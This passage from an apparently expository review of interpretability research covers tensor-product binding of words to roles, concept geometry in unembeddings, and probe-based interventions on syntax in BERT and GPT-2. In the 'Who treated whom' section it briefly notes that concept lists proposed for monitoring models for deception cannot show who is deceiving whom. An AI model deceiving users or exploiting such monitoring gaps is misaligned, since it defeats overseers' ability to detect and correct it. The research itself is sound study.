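High accuracy may also hide large errors in parts of the vector that do not affect the task. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the same formula to the last-layer vectors at the full stops of sentences like "the actor will see the chef", in which only the subject, verb and object vary. The formula explained 64% to 74% of the variance in three language models. The subject, verb and object completely determine the vector, and the formula can give each word in each role its own contribution. Unless the formula was poorly fitted, most of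 the remaining variance must come from combinations of words, such as a particular subject with a particular verb, which a sum with one term per word cannot represent.

### Editing one word or one position

Because the formula is a sum, it predicts that one part of a structure can be changed without affecting the rest. Subtracting the term for Z in third place and adding the term for U in third place should turn the vector for Q M Z into the vector for Q M U. McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the networks' real vectors and checked whether the output changed as predicted. In GPT-OSS, each edit had to change many vectors, since every later token is supposed to hold a copy of the edited word.

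They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. The examples they describe in detail mostly did better than that:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Replace an element of a list in code | 99% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
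| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause in the same way | 95.8% |

These edits are stronger evidence than the replacements because they leave most of the model's own vector in place, and the model has to respond correctly to the part that changed. If GPT-OSS did not use the distinction between subject and object adjectives, changing the adjective's role should not have moved it in the output.

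Replacing a word worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's vectors and left the later tokens alone. Moving a word worked much less well under this restriction. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors and to spread information about its place in the structure over several tokens.

### Grammar or word order

Moving an adjective changes both its grammatical position and its place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues separated the two with pairs of edits such as these:

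- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian. → The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the *popular* librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian. → The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the *popular* librarian.

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but they change its grammatical position differently. The first moves it from a phrase attached to the subject into the object, and the second moves it from the object into a phrase attached to the object. If GPT-OSS tracked only word order, the two edits would be interchangeable.

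They were not. The edit that matched the sentence's grammar succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. The table gives the success rates of the wrong edit from each pair for both sentence types.

| Phrase or clause involved, and direction | Active to passive | Past to present |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, adjective moves later | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Prepositional phrase, adjective moves earlier | 3%, 0% | 3%, 7% |
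| Relative clause, adjective moves later | 0%, 3% | 4%, 38% |
| Relative clause, adjective moves earlier | 53%, 7% | 39%, 61% |

The matching edits succeed even though their roles do not include word positions, so the same role has to work wherever the object appears in the sentence. But the 61% success rate of a wrong edit suggests that word order plays some part.

This result may differ from the one at the full stops, where positions beat syntax, because the experiments concern different vectors. The first looked only at the full stop, after the model had read a sentence without having to do anything with it. The second changed the vectors of many tokens, including the adjective and the words after it, during tasks that require knowing which noun is the subject. The choice of model does not explain the difference, since GPT-OSS was among the models in both experiments. GPT-OSS could keep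 a list of the words at the full stop and still record grammatical positions at the words themselves. This would also fit the structural probe's success, which does not depend on a tree at the full stop.

It is also possible that GPT-OSS analyses grammar more thoroughly when the task calls for it. McCoy and colleagues did not compare the same vectors with and without a grammatical task, which would have tested this.

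### Binding or one concept per pair

A network could distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" without binding words to roles, by using one direction for "cats as subject" and an unrelated direction for "cats as object". With 10,000 words and 100 positions, it would need a million such directions, whereas a tensor product builds a direction for every pair from 10,100 vectors. McCoy and colleagues consider separate directions implausible for this reason, but a language model has billions of parameters and might use them for the most common pairs.

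An ordinary DISCOVER fit cannot show whether the network combines letters and places in a regular way, because W can assign an independent vector to every filler-role pair if the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions. The researchers therefore trained new DISCOVER models without certain pairs and tested them on inputs that contained those pairs. For example, the training examples included C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. DISCOVER can predict the vector for an omitted pair only if the network combines letters and places regularly.

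The baseline is a generous estimate of how often DISCOVER would succeed by chance. If DISCOVER places every familiar pair correctly and assigns the remaining n fillers at random to the remaining n places, it succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one in six with three unseen pairs.

They first tried the test on two artificial encoders whose structure they knew. One used a tensor product, and the other gave every pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well when it had seen all the pairs. On unseen pairs, it succeeded with the tensor product but failed completely with the random vectors.

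Nearly all the trained networks behaved like the tensor product. On full stops from three language models, DISCOVER got 86% to 90% of the outputs right with five unseen pairs at once, against a baseline below 1%. For GPT-OSS, it clearly beat the baseline on five of the six tasks. The exception was arithmetic, where it got 43% right with two unseen pairs, against a baseline of 50%. It also failed to beat the baseline on full stops in the first layer of some models. These percentages come from the pairs the researchers used for tuning, but results on the separate test pairs were similar overall.

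The result depends on penalising DISCOVER for using more dimensions than it needs. Without this penalty, the score on the full stops was 0%. The penalty affects only the analysis and could not create regularity in the network's vectors, so this dependence does not undermine the conclusion. But the 0% score shows how easily a flexible version of the formula memorises pairs.

The pairs were withheld only from DISCOVER. The networks' training data included them, or at least could have, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can handle a word in a position where it has never occurred. Earlier work suggests that networks often cannot. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce regular vectors only for the combinations that occur in the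 training data.

### Deriving other methods from unbinding

If hidden states are tensor products, we should be able to calculate why the usual methods for studying them work. Zhang and McCoy fitted the tensor product formula once for each network, then used the fitted vectors to build several other tools without training each one separately.

A linear probe can identify the subject of a sentence by undoing W to get an approximate tensor product, unbinding the subject role, and comparing the result with the vector of every known word. Each step is linear up to a constant, so a single matrix and a constant vector can do all three. On Qwen3-8B, probes built this way identified the subject, verb and object with 98% to 100% accuracy, almost the same as trained probes. They did less well on ModernBERT, where the constructed subject probe scored 90% and the trained one 99%. The construction also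 shows that the subject and object probes compare against the same word vectors and differ only in the role they unbind, which training them separately would not reveal.

Researchers have long known that differences between vectors can be consistent, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving roughly "queen". The formula predicts the same for sequences:

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩

The last two sequences on the left differ only in second place, where one has 1 and the other has 5. Subtracting their vectors leaves only the term that turns a 1 in second place into a 5. In small recurrent networks, the vector nearest the left-hand side was the correct one 99.2% of the time. Calculating the difference from the fitted formula worked at least as well.

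In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see which parts affect the output. Zhang and McCoy used pairs of prompts that differed only in their subject, such as "linguist" or "actor". They calculated one prompt's hidden state from the other's by exchanging the subject's term, rather than running the model on both prompts. In all three language models they tested, the effects across layers and positions had a correlation above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching. They also derived a sparse autoencoder with one feature for each combination of word and role.

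These derivations support the formula less than they appear to, because the same results would follow if a network had an unrelated direction for every word in every role. Its hidden states would still be sums of one term per pair, so the unchanged terms in an analogy would cancel as before. Linear probes would work too, as long as the directions were distinct enough. The evidence for binding therefore comes from unseen pairs, which Zhang and McCoy also tested. In their small networks, replacing the hidden state with an approximation that involved at least one unseen pair gave the correct output 94% of the time.

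Tensor products also relate to the linear representation hypothesis, because multiplying out the formula gives a sum of vectors W(f ⊗ r), each a direction for one word in one role. A search for single directions can find these directions, but it treats "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as separate features and misses what they have in common.

Some tensor products cannot be read linearly. In a few of Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks, linear probes were unreliable at certain positions, yet replacing the hidden state with its tensor product approximation almost never changed the output. A possible explanation comes from the small networks of Csordás and colleagues, which stored each position at a different order of magnitude. Their code resembles a tensor product whose role vectors all point the same way and have lengths such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01. These roles are not linearly independent,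 so linear unbinding fails.

### Who treated whom

A method for reading a hidden state can miss a binding that the state contains. *A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, November 2026) examines such a case in the verbalizable workspace, Gurnee and colleagues' term for a small part of the hidden state that researchers can translate into words. To translate it, researchers find, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction in the hidden state that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token. The most active directions give a list of concepts that the model may be processing. Researchers have proposed using such lists to monitor models for signs of deception, but a bare list of concepts would look the same whether the model was deceiving the user or the user was deceiving the model.

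Dawlah and colleagues used 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. They varied who did something to whom, the order in which the two people appeared, and the grammatical construction, so that word order could not reveal the roles. They then used linear probes to predict a person's role from the vector at the end of the sentence, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

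| Part of the hidden state | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part of the same size as the workspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Probes recovered less information about roles from the workspace than from a random part of the same size. This was still true when the probes could multiply pairs of dimensions, which may be necessary for reading a role from a tensor product.

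The high scores in the first row come from probes trained and tested on the same pair of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, well below chance. They attribute this to the set-up of the test. Tensor products offer a more specific explanation. If the doctor and the nurse exchange the roles of agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted on), the code changes by

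(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

up to its sign. The direction of this change depends on the two people as well as the roles. A linear probe that has learned it for a doctor and a nurse may be useless for a driver and a passenger, or even systematically wrong. At the token of the person in question, probes on the full hidden state did transfer to new pairs, but only with 59% to 64% accuracy.

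Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by pushing hidden states along a role direction. On Gemma-3-12B, this made the model more or less likely to name a given person as the one who had acted. But the push had much the same effect whether that person was the agent or the patient, and it changed the difference between the two cases no more than a push along the direction of someone who was not in the sentence. The push therefore seems to have changed the model's answer without changing the binding. The edits may also have been too weak, because the same method failed on all three models in a check where it should have turned one person into another.

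Removing the ten most active workspace directions had no role-specific effect on Qwen3.6-27B, and the results for Gemma-3-12B were either negative or unclear. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the person's own token reduced accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%. Accuracy on a control question about the people's professions was still 92%, and removing random directions caused almost no role-specific damage. So in at least one model, tracking roles depends on something in the workspace, although a linear probe can hardly read roles from it. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only instruction-tuned model of the three and was also larger than Gemma-3-12B, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters.

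## Taxonomies of word meanings as directions and subspaces

A taxonomy, unlike a syntax tree, is the same for every sentence, so a model can represent each concept in the taxonomy with one fixed vector. A natural place to look for these vectors is the unembedding matrix, the last component of a language model, which holds a fixed vector for every token the model can output.

The probability of token y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where λ is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of y. Adding a vector v to λ changes the log odds between tokens y₁ and y₀, log(P(y₁)/P(y₀)), by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

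### Why a refinement should be perpendicular to its parent

The model's behaviour does not settle which unembedding vectors are perpendicular. Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix and every λ by the inverse of its transpose leaves all probabilities the same but changes the angles between the unembedding vectors. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, remove this freedom with what they call the causal inner product. It makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is male or female and whether it is English or French. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

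g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

After this step, the vocabulary has the same spread in every direction.

Adding the vector for "animal" to the hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of "dog" and "cat". Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the animal vector. With a suitable origin, all other words have an inner product of 0 with it. Park and colleagues then scale the animal vector so that its inner product with each animal word equals its squared length.

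The animal vector must not favour birds over other animals either. The difference between the bird vector and the animal vector represents that contrast, so Park and colleagues conclude that

animal · (bird − animal) = 0

The bird vector is thus the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement. The owl vector adds a further refinement, perpendicular to both.

Categories that exclude one another, such as mammal, bird and fish, should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along that line could not make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammal and bird, so a model could not set the three probabilities freely. The animal vector is perpendicular to the simplex because adding it must not change the relative probabilities of the categories.

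### Animal, bird and owl in a Pythagorean embedding

A Pythagorean embedding has the same right angles if its root is at the origin. With "organism" as the root and one axis per edge, the vectors are:

| Concept | organism–animal | animal–bird | bird–owl | animal–fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| owl | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting animal from bird gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. Subtracting bird from owl gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to both animal and bird. Each refinement lies on the axis of its own edge, and the parent uses only the axes of edges higher in the tree, so the two are perpendicular. The origin matters because moving all the points by (0, 5, 0, 0) would preserve every distance but change the inner product of animal with bird − animal from 0 to 5.

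In Park and colleagues' theory, as in this table, squared lengths add up along a path down the tree. But a Pythagorean embedding also requires siblings' refinements to be perpendicular to each other, and their theorem does not constrain that angle. If the refinements for bird and fish pointed in opposite directions, both would still be perpendicular to animal, but the squared distance between bird and fish would be 4 instead of 2.

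### The WordNet tests

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a vector space of 2,048 dimensions. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. The words for "animal" included those for every kind of animal. To estimate a concept's vector, they looked for a direction along which the projections of its words had a high average and little spread.

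Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0.

They also calculated how adding a vector for one contrast would change the log odds between words on its two sides, and between words in a narrower contrast:

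| Contrast added | Change in its own log odds | Narrower contrast | Change in its log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 | crystal → food | 0.38 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 | athlete → player | −0.15 |

These are averages over many word pairs. For mammals and reptiles the standard deviation was 1.22, which corresponds to a factor of 3.4 in the odds, so the animal vector does shift the odds toward the mammal in some pairs and toward the reptile in others. The calculation also used the words from which Park and colleagues had estimated the vectors.

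For most noun concepts, the cosine between the parent's vector and the child's refinement was close to 0. The results were similar for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the cosines were clearly different from 0, so the right angles depend on the choice of inner product.

### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that almost any set of vectors would pass these tests. Two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, because the cosine between them has a standard deviation of only 0.022. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words, and found similar right angles and simplices. They also found this geometry for the animal categories when they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with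 a random one.

The simplices are weak evidence because four random points in a high-dimensional space almost never lie in one plane. A reader commenting on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the objection, reported that randomly drawn tokens also form simplices, though with corners closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

Whitening makes the problem worse because it pushes the vectors towards right angles. Golechha and colleagues imagine a model with six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions, in which whitening has made all the token vectors perpendicular. They call a, b and c "bleggs", and a alone a "lant". If the vectors have length 1 and a concept's vector is the average of its tokens, then

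blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = 1/3

so blegg is perpendicular to lant − blegg, although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues use sums instead of averages, for which this relation fails.) Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so it can only approximate this situation.

The example does fail the test of siblings. The refinements for a and b meet at 120° instead of 90°, and the vectors for a and b have a cosine of 0, whereas bird and fish in the Pythagorean table have a cosine of 0.5. The random-vector objection also does not explain the substantial cosines that Park and colleagues found between sibling concepts in Gemma. Those cosines almost vanished when they shuffled the vectors.

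### The reply and a fairer control

Kiho Park replied in a comment that one of the critics' plots, which seemed to show that joy and sadness were perpendicular, had not used an estimated vector for joy. When Park used one, the cosine between the two emotions was 0.22. The critics had expected a negative value for opposites, so it is still unclear whether the inner product represents opposites sensibly.

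Park also pointed to new baselines in a revised version of the paper. One replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, which moved the cosine between parent and refinement far from 0. Lee and colleagues note that such a shift is almost guaranteed. If child and parent are unrelated, their inner product is about 0, so the parent's inner product with child − parent is about minus the parent's squared length. For vectors of equal length, the cosine is then about −0.71.

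Shuffling the unembedding vectors is a better control. At first the shuffled vectors also passed the test because, as with the bleggs, the child's words are among the parent's words. Park and colleagues then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that the child's sample no longer lay entirely within the parent's. The cosines for shuffled vectors fell to around −0.2, while those for Gemma's real vectors stayed near 0.

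This difference supports only a modest conclusion. For averages of perpendicular word vectors, the cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, because part of the parent's sample no longer overlaps with the child's. Real vectors avoid this drop if words in a category are similar enough that a different sample gives a similar average, and if birds score about as high on the animal vector as other animals do. A fairer control would estimate parent and child from separate words and compare the true parent with a plausible wrong one. In the Pythagorean table, replacing owl's parent with "fish" gives a cosine of −0.41, compared with 0 for the true parent and −0.71 for an unrelated concept of equal length.

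The method also requires concepts whose words are single tokens, and its theory covers only the last layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies longer names by fitting linear maps from a child concept's hidden state at an earlier layer to its parent's at a later one, for example from "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player". Gangloff (2026) applied Park and colleagues' estimator to mathematical concepts defined by whole texts in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, and found that the orthogonality did not hold.

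### A taxonomy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the geometry without assuming that a model needs it. Words that are close in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. If R is how many times more often two words appear together than chance would predict, Nava and Wyart measure their association by

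M = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1)

which is 0 at chance level and cannot exceed 2. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, learns vectors whose inner products approximate a table of such associations.

In English Wikipedia, the average association fell roughly exponentially with taxonomy distance d:

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235 d)

The associations at distances 0 to 4 are 1.97, 0.57, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01. An association of 0.57 means that a parent and child appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance would predict. For siblings, the factor is about 1.2.

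Nava and Wyart's example has seven words. "Organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Replacing each distance d with f(d) gives a 7-by-7 table of inner products. The principal components of the vectors are the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a pattern of weights, one per word, that is only scaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and patterns with larger eigenvalues account for more of the vectors' arrangement.

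Take the pattern with +1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the rest. Every other word is equally far from the two, so their contributions cancel and its entry stays 0. The entry for "bird" becomes f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, and that for "fish" becomes −1.80. The pattern has come back multiplied by 1.80, so it is an eigenvector. The full list is:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words with the same sign | 3.47 |
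| Plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Mainly "organism" against the four most specific words | 1.73 |
| Two further mixtures of branch and level | 1.20 and 1.06 |

The first component does not separate the branches. The next captures the broadest division, and later ones capture finer divisions. The bird–fish and flower–tree patterns have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector. A principal component from real data may therefore combine both divisions.

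Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for every tree with the same number of branches at each node, provided that the association is positive and falls with distance. For each node, a small matrix describes the patterns that contrast its branches. The matrix for a shallow subtree is a corner of the one for a deeper subtree, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix cannot lower its largest eigenvalue. WordNet is irregular, so the theorem applies only approximately.

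### Why an exponential always gives possible inner products

Some tables of numbers can't be the inner products of any set of vectors. For example, if a tree has one center node joined to three leaves, no vectors for its nodes have inner products of 1 at distance 0, 0.7 at distance 1 and 0.1 at distance 2. Inner products that decay exponentially with tree distance are possible for every tree, as a short construction shows.

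Let r be the factor by which the inner product shrinks with each edge, here e^(−1.235) = 0.29. The root's vector has length 1. Each child's vector is r times its parent's vector plus a piece of length √(1 − r²) in a new direction, perpendicular to all existing vectors. The child's squared length is therefore r² + (1 − r²) = 1. The new piece adds nothing to the child's inner product with any existing word, so that inner product is r times the parent's. Each edge thus contributes one factor of r, and two words at distance d have an inner product of r^d. Multiplying all the vectors by √1.967 gives Nava and Wyart's table.

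The result also follows from Schoenberg's work on distances. Every tree has a Pythagorean embedding, in which squared Euclidean distance equals tree distance. The exponential of negative tree distance is therefore an RBF kernel, which is always a valid inner product.

Like a Pythagorean embedding, the construction gives each edge a new direction, but it also shrinks the parent's contribution at each step. The vector for the word "animal" is therefore not perpendicular to bird − animal (their cosine is −0.60). However, Park and colleagues' vectors represent whole categories. Using the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish" as the animal vector changes the cosine to −0.04, although in such a small tree this is mostly because the average includes "bird".

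### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart built word2vec-style vectors from the 2,048 largest positive eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table instead of training word2vec. The table also has negative eigenvalues, which no set of vectors can reproduce, but the vectors still showed the decay with distance. For Gemma-2B, they used the whitened unembedding vectors.

They sampled binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root concepts. For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the k largest components in the data with the corresponding space in the theory. The overlap is 1 for identical spaces and averages k/15 for random ones. In both word2vec and Gemma, the overlap was well above that for shuffled words. It was also higher than in a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors but swapped their positions in the tree, so general similarity among the words does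 not explain the result.

The result for Gemma also held without whitening, so it is more robust than the right angles Park and colleagues reported. The overlap was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, though still above the controls. In those middle-layer tests, Nava and Wyart gave the models only the word itself, such as "Animal", and did not search for the best layer.

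Nava and Wyart then applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors computed from the fitted exponential alone. The cosines between parents and refinements were again near 0. Random parents gave values far from 0, but they do so almost regardless of the geometry, so that comparison adds little evidence. The near-zero cosines still show that Park and colleagues' result does not require a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

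### Function or statistics

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from a model's ability to make animal words more likely without changing which animal is most likely. Nava and Wyart derive it from the text and argue that the geometry may be useful for this but does not arise because of it. The same pattern in word2vec favours Nava and Wyart's account only to a degree, since word2vec also learns by predicting nearby words.

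The two accounts make different predictions where word counts and taxonomy disagree. Suppose "owl" appears near "mouse" more often than near "sparrow". If co-occurrence shapes the geometry, the owl vector should point more towards "mouse" than their distance in WordNet suggests. If the function determines it, adding the bird vector should still raise "owl" and "sparrow" equally and leave "mouse" unchanged. Nava and Wyart's theory averages over such deviations, so their tests do not show which account is right. Another test would define an invented taxonomy in a prompt. If its concepts were at right angles, this could not be because the invented words had often appeared together in training.

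Co-occurrence is also symmetric. "Owl" appears near "bird" as often as the reverse, so that pair's count cannot show which concept is broader. Gangloff examined this using 101 kinds of mathematical structure, such as groups and rings, and recorded which kinds include which others. For each kind, Gangloff averaged a model's hidden states over texts about it and subtracted the average for all concepts. In models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, these vectors reflected how close two kinds were in the hierarchy but not which included the other.

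Word statistics from the same texts reflected closeness at least as well as the concept vectors did. Once Gangloff removed what these statistics explained, nothing about closeness remained in the concept vectors, which supports the statistical account for averaged concept vectors. But a probe on the models' hidden states could tell whether a particular object was an instance of a structure, while the same probe failed on word statistics. This shows that the models represent something about class membership that these word statistics miss.

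## Whether models use the tree geometry that probes find

Structural probes can rebuild much of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's hidden states, but BERT's later layers may not use the geometry that the probes find. Hidden states have to encode the words and their order, and tree-like geometry could be a by-product of this, much as the geometry of taxonomies may be a by-product of word counts. Testing whether a model depends on the tree geometry therefore requires intervening on the hidden states.

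### Information that stays unused

Models can fail to act on information that a probe can decode. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) compares probes with models' own answers on a task with eight classes of geometric constraint. Across eight models, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.73, while the answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. One model gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Correcting for preferences for particular answers raised the models' scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38.

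In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models received a random walk on a graph whose nodes were words. They reliably chose a valid next word when continuing the walk directly, but often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a separate reply. Their hidden states represented the graph about equally well in both cases.

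Probe scores also do not show how much of a hidden state a property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses probing by using linear regression to predict hidden states from known properties of each word. It then leaves out one group of properties and measures how much more variance goes unexplained. For BERT, leaving out syntax made the prediction worse even though the regression still had a fixed vector for each word, so the syntax group explains some variance that word identity does not. Leaving out the word vectors made the prediction worse still.

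This is weaker evidence for trees than it seems. The syntax group contains depths but no distances between words. It also includes each word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, which are not syntactic, and BERT receives word positions as input. The method is observational, as Shen and colleagues point out, so it cannot show what BERT uses.

### Removing a subspace

The simplest intervention is ablation. If P projects onto the directions that a probe uses, researchers replace each hidden state h with h − Ph and run the rest of the model. Removing any directions can do damage, so they also need a control, usually a random subspace of the same dimension. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses this control for the directions in which a model tracks the number of characters in a line. Removing those directions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break,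 which is good evidence that they have a specific role. One caveat in the paper is that a subspace may hold other features in superposition.

A few random directions contain almost none of the variation among hidden states, while a probe's directions may contain a lot, so removing the same number of each may not remove the same amount of variation. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a more closely matched control. It removes the average vectors of grammatical templates and compares this with removing the same averages after shuffling them among the templates. Only removing the correct averages made it much harder for a probe to identify a sentence's template. This shows that the removal eliminated information about the template, but not that the model had been using that information.

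Another safeguard is to predict which sentences the damage should affect most. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) switches off features associated with grammatical errors and requires the effect to be larger on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones. It also compares this effect with that of switching off random features.

Even a clear change in behaviour can have an unintended cause. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines edits that remove language-specific directions to improve multilingual reasoning. Such an edit can raise accuracy just by switching the answer to English or Chinese. The most accurate edit did worse when the answer also had to be in the language of the question.

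### Moving hidden states toward another parse

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) changed one tree into another instead of removing syntax. BERT had to fill the blank in ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the boy and the dog are both falling, and "was" if the woman saw the boy and only the dog is falling.

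The two readings have different trees. With "were", "dog" attaches to "boy", so their tree distance is 1. With "was", the path runs from "boy" through "saw" and "falling" to "dog", so the distance is 3. Tucker and colleagues trained distance and depth probes on BERT-large, then kept the probes fixed and adjusted the hidden states by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one of the two trees. They then ran the remaining layers on the edited states. Both trees are valid for the sentence, and the two edits use the same method but should have opposite effects, so each edit serves as a control for the other.

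Edits with distance probes worked as predicted. On 243 sentences of this kind, edits to model layers 4 to 21 with a three-layer distance probe raised the probability of plural verbs more when the target was the plural tree than when it was the singular tree. Results were similar for sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the blank can hold an adverb or a new subject. Edits with depth probes had no consistent effect.

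This goes further than Chen and Chin's verb swaps, which changed probe distances but did not test the model's output. It is evidence that models use information about tree distance, but not necessarily that they use a Pythagorean embedding. The linear distance probe had weaker effects than the probes with extra non-linear layers, which can transform the hidden states before computing any distance. The directions a probe uses may also carry related information, such as whether "dog" is the subject of a singular verb.

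The same method found no consistent effect in a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. The model read "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and had to answer who had the telescope. The edits changed the tree that the probe read, but the answer depended more on which layer was edited than on which tree the edit targeted. The model might not use syntax for such questions, or the edits might have changed the wrong part of the hidden state.

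### Redundant copies

The second explanation is possible because a model can store the same information twice. Suppose a hidden state contains a word's depth in two coordinates, as (3, 3), and the model reads the first while the probe reads the second. Editing the depth to 1 through the probe gives (3, 1), and the model's output stays the same. Ablating the probe's coordinate also leaves the output unchanged, because the copy the model reads is still there.

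Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for such overlap in BERT-base by estimating how much information the first and second halves of a hidden state contain about a word's depth. The estimates were 2.2 and 2.6 nats for the halves and 2.7 for the whole vector, so most of the information in one half is also in the other. These values are probably too high, since 2.7 nats is enough to distinguish 15 equally common depths, and word depths in newspaper text vary less than that. If overfitting inflated the estimates, the true overlap is uncertain.

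They solved this with a dropout probe, which is trained with a random part of its input hidden at each step. In the example, the probe cannot rely on the second coordinate alone, so it learns to use both, and an edit through it changes both copies. With dropout, depth edits changed BERT's word predictions, which they had barely affected before. Edits now also changed the question-answering model's answers, most clearly for sentences of the boy-and-dog type. Some of the improvement for distance probes came from longer training rather than dropout.

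Dropout made the probes worse at parsing, but edits made with them had larger effects, so the probe that parses best is not necessarily the best one for testing whether a model uses the tree geometry. However, editing with a probe that uses every informative part of a hidden state is also more likely to change something other than syntax. Comparing edits toward two different target trees reduces this problem but does not remove it.

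Tucker and colleagues found that the edits had no effect in two models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. But the tests were not very sensitive, because both models output "yes" for every ambiguous example before and after the edits, and one already got 99% of a second set right. Agarwal and colleagues note that the original method's effects were not robust across models or probes.

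### Partial trees in GPT-2

Unlike BERT, which sees the whole sentence at once, GPT-2 has to predict the next word before the tree is complete. After "Even though the band left the party", the party may be what the band left, or it may be the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". GPT-2 cannot revise the hidden states of earlier words when it reaches "went", but *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy et al., 2022) found that it does not need to. The structural probe places "went" closer to "party" than "left" is, which changes the minimum spanning tree without moving the earlier points.

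A spanning tree connects all the words, so it cannot represent an unfinished parse. Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to imitate a parser that keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, the parser either joins the top two trees, with either root as the head, or moves on to the next word. One probe predicted the parser's action from the structural probe's distances and depths. Another assumed no geometry and fed the hidden states of the top two trees' roots to a small neural network. A third used no explicit stack.

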